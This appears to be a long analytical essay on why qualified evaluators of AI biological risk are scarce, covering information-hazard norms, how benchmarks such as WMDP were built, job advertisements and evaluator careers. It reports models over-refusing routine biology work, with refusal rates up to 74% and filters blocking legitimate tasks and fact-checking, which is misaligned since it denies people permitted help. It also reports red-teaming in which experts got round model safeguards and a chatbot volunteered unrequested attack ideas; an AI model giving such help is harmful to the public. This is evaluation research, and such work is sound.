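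### What newcomers say

Crawford and colleagues used only a hypothetical graduate to illustrate how secrecy drives newcomers away, but others in the effective altruism movement have described what they saw themselves. One critic of the movement's biosecurity community complained in an online discussion that junior members defer to senior ones without understanding their reasons. Senior members disagree about what counts as hazardous, so junior members can't learn from examples what to treat as hazardous.

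The critic thought that one large funder effectively controlled who could enter the community. The funder's staff were unusually cautious about hazardous information and had too little time to explain their thinking to people individually. A researcher who read a draft of the complaint added that many junior people fixate on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and seem afraid to explore others. A sympathetic professor outside the community reportedly couldn't see how its members expected to solve a problem they could not discuss.

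These accounts describe well how people can enter a field and still fail to learn its reasoning. They are weaker evidence of a shortage, because they contain little information about how many people left or never joined. They also mostly concern strategy, such as which defences to fund, rather than the skills of writing or grading a test.

A person who ran another organisation's biosecurity grants replied that information hazards were only one of many causes of the field's opacity. The grant-maker said the organisation could share more if it found the time to write things up and worried less about public relations and its dealings with possible donors. Gregory Lewis replied similarly to Crawford and colleagues. People who hold information have an interest in describing their secrecy as ordinary busyness, but this reply is more credible because the grant-maker was admitting to faults that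 would be easier to fix than a real hazard.

The critic proposed correspondingly modest remedies, including a manual on what is hazardous, a trusted person whom newcomers could text with questions, and a moderated private forum. These should help if hazards are the main obstacle, but if the problem is mainly busy people and nervous press officers, the manual may go unread and nothing else may change.

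In a later online discussion about working on AI's biological risks, one participant said there were few good routes into work on the worst biological threats, largely because of concerns about information hazards. The person who had started the discussion agreed that such caution had stifled a lot of talent development, and thought this lack of development was probably the biggest reason people chose AI work over biosecurity. They also mentioned AI's better pay and excitement, which had influenced their own career choice more than doubts about how serious biological risks are. Both participants could only partly know why other people had stayed away.

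The person who started the discussion had also heard from people in biosecurity that money was available but that they lacked entrepreneurs who could run a large project, with or without a background in biology. A lack of access to secret biology doesn't explain this shortage.

A chemist with a doctorate gives a more encouraging account of entering the field. Colleagues in AI safety kept assuming that anyone with a chemistry background worked on biosecurity, and recommended BlueDot's course. After six days of it, the chemist wanted to work more on biological threats and was already building small benchmarks and looking for collaborators. The chemist doesn't describe information hazards as an obstacle. However, the course discussions were about pandemics, and building a small benchmark at home is very different from designing a trial of weapons risk. People who gave up are also less likely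 to write accounts like this one.

### Scientists who agreed to test chatbots

Some prominent biologists do accept this work. The microbiologist David Relman tested one company's product before its release, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Morse notes that Relman and Arturo Casadevall had warned that restrictions on pathogens might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

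Relman asked the newspaper to treat the name of the pathogen and certain other details as information hazards and not print them, because he feared inspiring an attack, according to La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish translation of the same article. He also refused to name the chatbot, but for that he cited a confidentiality agreement with the company. The agreement would stop him from telling a future employer which product he had tested even if biosecurity had no norms about information hazards.

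Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has spent years testing AI systems, made a similar choice without refusing the work. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt gave the newspaper some of his conversations with chatbots but withheld others he felt were too dangerous to share. Experts gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in total.

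Scientists can hold strong views about hazardous information and still be willing to test models. Esvelt, who has a reputation for alarming predictions, is one of the field's most active testers. For people like him, the norm affects what they publish much more than whether they take part. But the article is about scientists who agreed to test models, so we can't use it to estimate what share of those invited accepted.

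They also had established careers before they started testing. Relman has a post at Stanford and a record of advising the federal government, so he loses little if nobody can see his transcripts. A postdoc who spent the same evenings testing the same chatbot would have a confidential project on her CV and fewer papers than her competitors. She might reasonably decline for this reason, even if she had no moral objection.

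The work can also be unpleasant. The chatbot gave Relman ideas for an attack that he had not asked about, and he was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Distress, or the feeling that a company has ignored their findings, could lead willing testers to refuse the next invitation. Companies could address both problems, which have little to do with secrecy.

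### Why a scientist might refuse

A scientist who refuses to test AI models because she fears her questions will leak and help an attacker is responding to an information hazard. The 69 people in the 2007 survey who dropped a project are the nearest equivalent. Another scientist might refuse because she objects to helping an AI company improve its product, or because she thinks the company will use her name to reassure the public. Those objections are also moral, but relaxing the norms on hazardous information would not remove them.

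Interviews offer some evidence that fear for their reputations affects whether researchers stay in a field. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety officers and others who had to follow American biosecurity policies. Some researchers were frustrated that members of the public, and of the biosecurity community itself, stigmatised their work, and such frustration may contribute to some people's decisions to leave their fields. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that the biosecurity community's attitudes push experts away. But the interviews covered only a limited number of people, and Berger and colleagues say that hardly any figures exist on how many workers have been lost because of such policies.

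Reputation also matters to funders. Investigators withdrew at least one proposal to the National Institutes of Health after the reviewing panel raised concerns about misuse. They may not have shared those concerns and may have withdrawn it only because they saw they were unlikely to get the grant.

Legal burdens have led scientists to drop particular projects. In a 2006 survey that the National Academies cite, all 28 scientists who responded had eliminated at least one project because of the select-agent regulations, and all of them knew colleagues who had done the same. By comparison, 24% of scientists with select-agent experience reported changes in the larger survey, which asked about fear of misuse rather than regulations. The 28 respondents may also have had more to complain about than most scientists. A biologist who writes test questions does not need to register a pathogen, so this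 evidence mainly concerns evaluators who want to run laboratory trials.

Scientists who lack the time for this research can appear unwilling to do it. Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist, told Grant that the paperwork had made meaningful research almost impossible. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that in 1998 it had taken her about a month to get clearance for a highest-security laboratory. By 2010, newcomers needed six to nine months to enter the level below, where they would train. Hensley carried on and called the rules "the price of doing business". Berger and colleagues heard that, to save on security costs, many institutions had cut the number of staff with access to select agents and reduced their programmes for visiting scientists. Young scientists at those institutions lost the chance to train, whether or not they were willing.

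None of these surveys, interviews or publication records counts scientists who refused to build an uplift study. People who organise tests might complain if refusals were common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, who thought that slow testing was a central obstacle to reducing the risks. They blamed the speed of AI development, the difficulty of measuring practical skill in biology, and the division of responsibility among many agencies and companies. The findings don't mention scientists who refuse to take part. This is only slight evidence that refusal is not a major problem, because the experts had come to discuss risks, not recruitment, and people who avoid the subject would not have attended.

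AI companies and test builders could provide better evidence by publishing how many biologists they invited, how many accepted, and what reasons the others gave for declining. Those reasons would need careful interpretation, because "I'm too busy" is a polite way to decline without having to defend a position.

A randomised invitation would avoid relying on what people say. Researchers could invite 600 qualified life scientists to help build a real test, and vary four parts of the offer independently:

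- whether the questions concern a harmless proxy task or material closer to weapons
- whether contributors can stay anonymous
- whether the organisation provides a written legal opinion and pays for any legal defence
- whether the work takes two days or ten, at the same daily rate

Each version of each part would go to a random half of the scientists, so the same 600 people could test all four. If 20% accepted one version and 30% the other, comparing 300 scientists with 300 would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large effect from the harmless task would suggest that scientists were avoiding hazardous material, for moral reasons or out of caution. If only the shorter job made a difference, most of the supposed reluctance would be due to a lack of time.

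## How builders of biological tests worked within the norms

Several teams have recruited enough experts to build tests of dangerous biological knowledge and have published accounts of how they did it. These accounts give little sign that concern about information hazards deterred experts from taking part. But outsiders can't see much of what the experts made, and one team withheld even the name of the model it tested.

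### Who wrote the questions

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, was one of the first large public tests. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The project cost more than $200,000, or about $50 per question. The paper has more than 50 authors, including Kevin Esvelt and several people from SecureBio. The team built a public test because the existing ones were private, which they thought was holding back research on making models safer.

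The firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group used fewer people to build a test about bacterial weapons. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten biosecurity experts listed 117 tasks that an attacker might have to complete. The experts' current and former employers included the White House science office, the FBI and university medical departments. Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while working on those tasks.

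The eight non-experts were graduate students or people at a similar level, with little or no technical background in biology. Ackerman and colleagues wanted them because many real attackers would also know little biology. One was studying for a doctorate in criminology and terrorism. People without the rare combination of skills can therefore do part of this work, and doing it lets them see inside a project that outsiders can't.

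*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests whether AI agents refuse the right biological tasks. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks. The biology-software company LatchBio presents the test in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* and thanks eight of the contributors there by name, so they can show an employer that they took part.

A useful test therefore needs only about 10 to 15 experts, and a team can find that many even if a lot of scientists are reluctant. In the 2007 survey, 38% of the most cautious group had changed their research. If the same share of experts refused to take part in a test, a team that wanted 14 would have to ask only about 23.

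Relaxing the norms would not supply testers who have developed a biological weapon or planned an attack with one. Ackerman and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody on their project had done either. They had to reason from past cases, and a real attacker might think of something they had missed.

### What the builders took out

Li and colleagues ranked biological knowledge by how hazardous it was, from general facts, such as what mitochondria do, to instructions for making a weapon. They took their questions from the level in between, which covers knowledge that an attacker would need first or that is closely related to what he would need. Answers to these questions can help estimate whether a model knows how to make a weapon, even though the questions don't cover the instructions themselves.

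The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then judged each of the remaining biology and chemistry questions, and outside lawyers checked that publication complied with export rules. The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, about 7% of the total, and published the other 1,520.

Li and colleagues then used the 122 private questions to check whether the public ones were a good substitute. They gave both sets to two AI models, before and after trying to erase the models' hazardous knowledge. Each model was about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, so removing the most sensitive questions had barely weakened the test, at least for two models from 2023. The method is useful because the team could publish the comparison without publishing the private questions.

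Ackerman and colleagues, who built the bacterial test, held back far more. They restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because an attacker could use it as a blueprint. They thought the broader outline of nine categories was too abstract to add anything hazardous, but after a review they also removed the details of four categories from its public version.

People with "an established track record of AI safety work" can ask for the full outline. This condition is a reasonable way to keep attackers out, but it also excludes newcomers, who would need the material to build a track record. Requiring a reference from a university supervisor might exclude attackers nearly as well, and a student could get one.

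In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe a trial run of their test on an unnamed open-source model. The model seldom refused, and they feared that publishing its results would tell attackers which model to use. The fear is reasonable, but withholding the name means that nobody outside the team can repeat the test on the same model to check whether the graders were right.

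### How caution can use up experts' time

The bacterial test has no answer key. Ackerman and colleagues argue that this makes it safer to include real weapons agents in the questions, since someone who stole the test would get no answers. But without a key, somebody has to judge every response a model gives.

In the trial run, 15 experts did this. Each received between 200 and 400 responses and rated them on five scales:

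- how accurate the response was
- how complete it was
- how new it was compared with existing knowledge
- how likely an ordinary user would be to accept it
- how dangerous it would be if it became public

There were 942 responses to judge, so each got about three to six ratings. To test its next model, a company would have to find experts to repeat the work, whereas a computer can score a new model on WMDP in minutes.

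Precautions against information hazards can therefore worsen a shortage of evaluators even if they deter nobody, because each test takes more of the experts' time. Hazard wasn't the only reason for the extra work in this case. Ackerman and colleagues also think multiple-choice questions are too crude to measure the risk, and long answers are hard for a computer to grade. A team that agreed with them about multiple choice but did not fear theft could write a rubric and have an AI model do most of the grading.

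Bad software also wasted some of the experts' time. Three of the 15 used a new rating tool that skipped some questions, and all three eventually switched to the other tool, a large database that its users found hard to navigate. A programmer with no knowledge of biology could save these experts many hours.

### What Meta's private tests added

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how a company combines public and private tests. Meta was about to let anyone download Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing software. Meta divided its biological and chemical tests into three groups: public tests, private tests of skills that have both harmless and harmful uses, and private tests of work that applies directly to dangerous agents or deliberate substitutes for them.

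SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is in the middle group. It tests whether a model can give practical help with virology experiments that have gone wrong. Meta used a text-only subset of 101 questions. SecureBio would have a reason to keep the set closed even if every question were harmless, because models could be trained on it.

Meta published its scores on both the open and the closed tests, so we can check whether the closed ones led to a different conclusion. In the table, BioLP-Bench is a public test of whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test is a closed SecureBio test about organisms that worry biosecurity experts.

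| Model | WMDP biology (public) | BioLP-Bench (public) | Virology Capabilities Test (private) | Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 25.0% | 40.7% | 48.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 15.9% | 27.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 12.5% | 25.7% | 33.2% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 17.7% | 23.8% | 31.2% |

Judged by WMDP alone, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick look equally capable. The Virology Capabilities Test puts gpt-oss-120b 13 points ahead, but BioLP-Bench, which anyone can run, also puts it well ahead. Meta wanted to know whether its own model was more dangerous than models people could already download. An outsider using the two public tests, WMDP and BioLP-Bench, would have concluded, as Meta did, that it probably wasn't.

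The closed tests added a comparison with people. Human experts scored 22% on the virology questions and 31% on the human-pathogen ones, and even the weakest of the four models did about as well. That result is much more alarming than a ranking of models, and no one would have learned it from WMDP's scores alone.

This is one comparison of four models, all well behind the best models of 2026. Public tests also become less useful over time. Three of the four models scored above 80% on WMDP's biology questions, which leaves little room to tell better models apart, and the questions may be in a newer model's training data. A student can still learn a lot from WMDP about how to write and check questions, but less about the latest models.

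The same organisations also appear repeatedly in these projects. Frontier Design Group helped build the bacterial test and two of Meta's private ones. SecureBio supplied three of the tests Meta used, and its staff worked on WMDP. We would expect this repetition if people learned the work mainly inside a few organisations, but companies also tend to return to suppliers they know, even in fields without secrets.

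### Harmless substitutes in practice

One of Meta's own tests is a written version of a benign proxy task. Experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones and wrote procedures for obtaining and growing each. They added variants for different methods and conditions, which brought the total to 60 full-length procedures. From these they made 400 multiple-choice questions in which a model has to work out the order of the steps, correct the order, or find a missing step.

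The substitution made the questions less hazardous, but Meta still put them in its most restricted group. Using a harmless proxy therefore does not guarantee that outsiders can see the test.

A laboratory trial needs a proxy even more, because participants handle real material and the law limits what that material can be. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes Active Site's trial, in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used these tasks as a proxy for making a dangerous virus and the novices as a proxy for unskilled attackers.

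The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group with AI models or a group without them. The investigators did not know who was in which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned which group was which, so they couldn't choose a method that gave a more exciting result. The few earlier laboratory studies of this kind were short or had ten participants or fewer.

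Four people with AI help succeeded, compared with five who had only the internet. This finding of no significant uplift is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people succeeded. If the groups were about equal in size, the success rates were roughly 5% with AI help and 6.5% without it. The 95% confidence interval is wide enough that AI help might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or nearly tripled it.

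The trial also used models from mid-2025. Better ones have come out since, and its results can't show how much more they would help.

The proxy adds further uncertainty, because a harmless organism may be easier or harder to work with than a dangerous one. Unlike a real attacker, the volunteers didn't have to hide their work or obtain controlled material, but an attacker might be more determined and spend longer trying.

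Ackerman and colleagues raise another problem with proxies. A model learns from what people have written, which differs from one organism to another. There is less public information on laboratory work with the plague bacterium than with *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, but much more on the history of plague as a weapon. A model might therefore give better or worse help with the substitute than with the pathogen it stands in for.

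Li and colleagues' check on WMDP suggests a way to measure how well questions about harmless organisms stand in for questions about dangerous ones. A small group of vetted evaluators could give a model matched pairs of written questions, one about the harmless organism and one about the dangerous organism it replaces, and publish only how closely the scores agreed. Others could then use the harmless questions openly and know roughly how far to trust them. The method wouldn't work for tests of hands-on skill, since somebody would have to handle the dangerous organism.

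Proxies also help careers, because the people who ran the trial can show an employer the design, statistics and result without revealing how to make a weapon. Most newcomers can't afford to run a trial of this size, but a student could try the same design on a dozen classmates with a task such as culturing yeast.

### Whether a report can teach someone to build a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how AI companies should report their chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria and sample wording that companies can adapt. In one sample, the company is worried about a small group of attackers with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in science or a related subject. The company assumes that laboratory technique is a major barrier for them, so it tests whether a model gives expert advice on technique.

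A company can write all of this without revealing anything hazardous. It can also say whether its questions concern known or new pathogens. In another sample, the company admits that its benchmark does not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons, but says it still finds the results informative.

Meta's report shows how much a company can safely publish about a closed test. For its private tests, Meta gives the number of questions, the format and the models' scores with margins of error. It adds human scores for SecureBio's tests and lists the settings it used for each model. An example question is harder to publish, but the builder can write one about a harmless organism.

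A newcomer can learn the reasoning behind a test from reports like these. The sample wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes an attacker, then the obstacle that would probably stop him, then a test that measures whether a model removes that obstacle. *ABC-Bench* lists seven design principles for testing AI agents in biology. One is that a test's tasks should match the steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model would complete the whole path. Another is that builders should specify precisely which people they are comparing the models with.

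Meta's description of its 15 substitute organisms is nearly detailed enough to serve as instructions for building a similar benchmark. A biology student could follow it with three harmless bacteria, write her own procedures, and finish a small but respectable benchmark within a term.

She would still not know which of her questions were bad. People usually learn this when someone more experienced rejects a question and explains why, and published reports contain few such explanations. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) report starting with more than 7,000 candidate prompts for the bacterial test and keeping 1,010. The roughly 6,000 they rejected or merged might be more useful to a student than the ones they kept.

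Many of the rejected questions are probably less hazardous too. At the earlier stage, when the team cut 2,991 questions to 1,361, it threw out questions that were easy to answer without an AI model or made no sense. It also merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general. A question that anyone can answer with a search engine gives an attacker very little. But a long list of such questions could still show an attacker what to look up, so a team should publish only a selection, perhaps 50 rejected questions with a sentence on what was wrong with each. Two experts could check 50 questions in an afternoon.

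### When the model refuses to help a learner

Someone learning this work has to spend a lot of time asking AI models about biology, and many models refuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* gives some idea of how often. It contains 61 routine tasks, which are legitimate analyses that experts adapted from published research, and 46 fictional scenarios that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard.

LatchBio ran the tasks on 16 configurations, each a combination of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

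*RefusalBench* (2026), another test of refusals in biology, uses a measure called Youden's J to assess how well a model distinguishes between safe and dangerous requests. In its simplest form,

J = (share of dangerous requests refused) − (share of safe requests refused)

A perfect model would score 1, and a model that refused at random would score about 0. Nearly all of the configurations that LatchBio tested would score below 0, partly because the experts hid the hazards and avoided obvious warning words. The models might do much better with openly dangerous requests.

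Refusals seem to depend more on a request's wording than on its biology. Routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", and configurations that often refused routine tasks also tended to refuse hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91). With GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model processed them, while the model itself refused only 4%.

LatchBio also asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe to accept, which is close to what an evaluator does. In one GPT-5.5 configuration, the filter still blocked 40% of the routine tasks. A student comparing her own judgement with the model's would have lost those examples.

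She would probably also lose the most relevant ones. The gap between refusals of routine and hazardous tasks widened as the biosafety level rose from 1 to 3. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and set how strictly a laboratory must contain an organism. A learner would have less trouble with baker's yeast than with the viruses that evaluators most need to understand.

These refusals come from companies' product rules, not biologists' professional norms, so they are a separate obstacle, though the same worry motivates both. As in computer security, established evaluators can sometimes get less restricted versions of the models, but students are much less likely to.

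Downloadable models are a partial solution. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused only 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 3% to 4% of the questions in Meta's own proxy tests. But some downloadable models are more cautious. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests across all subjects.

Safeguards therefore probably slow people down more than they shut them out. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on learners, though it would be easy. A teacher could run the exercises from an introductory course on testing through the most popular models and count how many a student could not finish.

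Newcomers can also study the refusals themselves. A student can write pairs of safe and unsafe requests and measure which ones a model refuses. She can take some of the biology from public databases of drug targets and proteins, as *RefusalBench* does for its prompts.

### The tests nobody built

All of these accounts come from teams that succeeded, so they may make experts seem easier to recruit than they are. If 20 teams had tried to build a test and ten had given up because they couldn't find willing experts, those ten would probably have published nothing, while the other ten would have published papers much like these.

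The gaps in the finished tests are a little more informative. Li and colleagues left out information on how an attacker might release a pandemic pathogen, beyond what was in their questions about past weapons programmes, citing the hazard, so the norm clearly limited what their test covers. The bacterial test omits viruses, but Ackerman and colleagues describe it as a first trial of the method and plan to extend it. Meta's report lists no private dual-use tests of experimental design. Meta may have found no one to build one, or it may already have had enough other tests.

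Governments and companies also run tests they never describe in public. Ackerman and colleagues mention their own earlier experiments, which they can't discuss because of confidentiality agreements and security concerns. The people who built such tests have the weakest public portfolios, and studies of published papers leave them out.

Funders could supply much of the missing information. They know which test proposals they received, which they paid for, and which projects ended without a result, and they could ask each failed team whether it had lacked experts, money or permission. AI companies could publish a list of the tests they intend to build in the coming year and later report what happened to each. Even if the titles were vague, this would show how many tests were abandoned, and the companies could give the reason in a word or two.

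## What job advertisements and careers show

Companies and governments keep many of their tests private, but they must advertise for people to build them. Their 2026 advertisements give a fair idea of what they accept as proof of skill when candidates can't show their best work. For biology and chemistry posts, employers mostly ask for years of experience and hardly ever for published work. Experienced people can therefore get these jobs without a public portfolio, but newcomers usually have neither the experience nor the portfolio.

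### Which advertised jobs are evaluation

The best-known advertisement is Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026). Despite the title, the first listed duty is to design tests of what AI models can do in those subjects. The manager also reviews users' conversations for violations and responds quickly to dangerous requests. Anthropic wants a doctorate and at least five to eight years of experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, but its minimum education requirement is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so the doctorate may be negotiable. The salary is $245,000 to $285,000.

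In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 Anthropic openings for people to prevent misuse of its models. The jobs covered financial scams and cybercrime as well as weapons, and paid in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. One was for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms".

Enforcement staff find and stop people who misuse a model. Policy staff decide which requests the model should refuse. Examples include OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, a senior post on biological and chemical risks, and Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026). Strictly speaking, only people who build or run tests are evaluators, such as Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Many jobs mix these kinds of work. For example, Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional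 Weapons* (2026) both writes the policy and builds the tests.

The 32 openings are therefore a poor measure of how many evaluator jobs are vacant. They still affect the supply of evaluators, because a nuclear expert who takes an enforcement job is no longer available to write tests.

### What employers ask for

MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that appears to have reprinted a BBC report, described an OpenAI vacancy similar to Anthropic's chemical weapons post but paying up to $455,000. The two jobs differ more than their titles do. In its advertisement for *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, OpenAI offers $310,000 to $460,000 for someone to build tests, write grading rubrics and keep older tests working. The company asks for experience in machine-learning engineering or another technical field relevant to AI risk, but doesn't mention a background in biology or chemistry.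 The post seems to be the one OpenAI listed in January as *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), with identical pay.

OpenAI recruits its weapons experts separately. It wants its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to have at least eight years of technical CBRN experience, while experience of testing AI models is only "nice to have". In contrast, candidates for *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* must know deep learning, and knowledge of computer security is optional. That job mostly involves building safeguards, with some testing.

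The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a better comparison because it advertised jobs building tests in both biology and computer security. It wants its *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* to have a doctorate or equivalent practical experience, as well as experience judging dual-use risks. Its *Cybersecurity Engineer* needs only one kind of practical experience, such as hacking contests.

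| Post | Main work | Knowledge of the dangerous subject | Knowledge of AI | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical weapons and explosives | Tests, policy and enforcement | Doctorate, 5–8+ years | None mentioned | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Anthropic, conventional weapons | Policy and tests | Applied weapons expertise | Preferred | $245,000–$285,000 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical risks | Tests | None mentioned | Machine-learning engineering or similar | $310,000–$460,000 |
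| OpenAI, biosafety red-teaming | Red-teaming | At least 8 years | Optional | $158,400–$320,000 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity risks | Safeguards | Optional | Deep learning | $380,000–$500,000 |
| AISI, virologist | Tests | Doctorate or equivalent | Enough to work with researchers | £65,000–£145,000 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Tests | One kind of practical work | Interest in AI safety; Python | £65,000–£145,000 |

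OpenAI evidently doesn't expect to find many people who are expert in both weapons and machine learning. It hires weapons experts and machine-learning experts separately and has them work together, so the shortage of people with both kinds of expertise may limit the supply of testers less than it first appears.

OpenAI also pays more for machine learning than for knowledge of weapons. The midpoint of the salary range is $385,000 for the test builder who needs no biology and about $239,000 for the red-teamer with eight years of CBRN experience. But pay is a poor measure of how scarce each skill is in testing, because every AI company wants machine-learning engineers to build its models, while few employers compete for biodefence specialists. The pay gap is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that secrecy has made weapons expertise the scarcest skill.

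The two AISI posts fit the idea that biology is harder to enter than cyber security, since a year's professional experience can be enough for the cyber post, while the virologist needs much longer training. But the difference is partly because AISI wants a senior virologist, so a junior biology post would be a fairer comparison.

### Clearance and citizenship

Virologists at AISI must also pass Developed Vetting, which the institute says typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. *Expression of Interest*, the institute's general call for the same team, requires residence for five of the last ten years. A foreign virologist who has lived in Britain for six years might not apply after reading the first advertisement, even though she would meet the residence requirement in the second.

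For the cyber post, AISI requires only basic checks and prefers candidates who are eligible for a further counter-terrorism check. However, computer security jobs can also require strict vetting. For a post that applies AI to offensive security, the Alan Turing Institute requires candidates to be eligible for Developed Vetting, while it describes deep machine-learning expertise as welcome but not required.

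OpenAI limits its biological and chemical risks post to "U.S. persons" because the work may involve data under export control. The category includes citizens, permanent residents and refugees, but not foreign postdocs on temporary visas. Anthropic will sponsor visas for at least some candidates. Governments impose these restrictions, so biologists couldn't remove them by relaxing their norms about hazardous information.

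Independent testers can be much easier to work for, judging by SecureBio's modest requirements for question writers.

### How people get in

Steph Guerra moved from cancer research into government, and through government into testing AI models. On RAND's podcast, she said that her federal posts included the White House science office and, most recently, NIST, the US standards agency, where she worked on model testing. She credits her understanding of the risks to her work at the White House and with the national security community. An outsider could not easily have gained the same experience.

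Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), he describes starting as an academic, working for many years on US government projects at the contractor Signature Science, and returning to the university in 2025 to build a research programme on AI and biosecurity.

After Turner returned, he took notes on new benchmarks, uplift trials and company policies, thinking they could become the basis of an advanced undergraduate or graduate course. The notes became a review of hundreds of papers, which he began mainly as a primer for new members of his laboratory. This is good evidence against the first link of the claim, since one person reading the literature found enough for a course. However, a course on what tests measure might not teach students to build a test. When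 Turner tried to check his facts with AI models, nearly every model refused some of the material, so he gave up and checked it himself.

The employers seem to expect candidates from these routes. Anthropic prefers chemists who have worked with defence, intelligence or non-proliferation organisations, and AISI mentions Britain's defence laboratory and public health agency. The experience requirements also suggest that employers want expertise gained elsewhere, since nobody could have spent eight years testing chatbots for weapons risk by 2026.

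Experts may be able to learn the AI part of the job quite quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes more than 150 hours of work, or about four full working weeks, spread over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who learned to question the company's model, get round its safeguards and assess its answers. But these were top experts working on an early model, and they learned from company staff, using a private interface, so a beginner would need far longer.

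Two careers illustrate a route, but they are too few to estimate how many people take it. Researchers could record the previous jobs of everyone named on published biological tests, or of a random sample. With a sample of 100, they could estimate the share who came straight from ordinary university laboratories to within about ten percentage points. A large share would count against the idea that most evaluators need a closed apprenticeship, although the data would exclude people who work only on private tests.

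### What confidentiality leaves in a portfolio

Suppose a microbiologist spends a year testing models for an AI company under a confidentiality agreement, and the company publishes one paragraph about her findings. She can probably tell her next employer where she worked and for how long, but she may not be able to show any of the questions she wrote.

Such restrictions may become more common if companies give outside evaluators more access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) want companies to do this, and suggest limiting the risks through non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that switch off automatically, rooms where evaluators read documents on site, and access only to the information each person needs. These precautions are reasonable, but together they would leave an evaluator with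 little to take away from the work, and a junior one might never see how the whole test fits together.

Charnock and colleagues also mention the concern that evaluators who work for several companies could carry tacit knowledge from one to another, which companies worry would expose their technology. But skills also commonly spread when people change employers, so protecting trade secrets could slow the training of evaluators even if nobody were worried about weapons.

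Relaxing the norms on hazardous information would not cancel agreements like the one David Relman signed. Some secrecy does come from the subject, though. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because its work is sensitive, but it still offers staff opportunities to publish. Its cybersecurity engineers spend about a tenth of their time on research and communication, including papers and blog posts.

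An evaluator can get some credit without publishing her questions. Named authorship helps, but another employer can't tell from WMDP's long list of authors who wrote the best questions. Acknowledgements such as LatchBio's show that people took part, but not how well they did. A supervisor's reference can describe the quality of an evaluator's work without revealing the test. References work best when the new employer already knows the supervisor, so they mostly help people inside a small network.

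OpenAI's bio bounty programmes, which the biosafety red-teamer manages, could provide stronger proof. Outside researchers submit findings, and OpenAI judges how serious and new they are before it pays an award. If OpenAI let winners announce their awards, the awards could work much like the public credit researchers get for reporting software flaws. But OpenAI reviews applications and invites known experts, so a newcomer may find it hard to get in.

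Candidates can also produce new work from public material. For its conventional weapons role, Anthropic requires the ability to analyse weapons systems rigorously "using only open sources". An engineer who has spent ten years on classified projects could write such an analysis and show it to anyone. This would be harder in biology, because a careful analysis assembled from public papers may itself be an information hazard.

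AISI addresses this by testing candidates itself. Applicants for its virology roles complete a take-home exercise and then discuss it with a staff expert. This largely removes the need for a public portfolio, but only for people who reach the exercise. AISI first reviews a CV and short written answers, then holds a screening interview, so it may reject a capable person whose CV has little on it.

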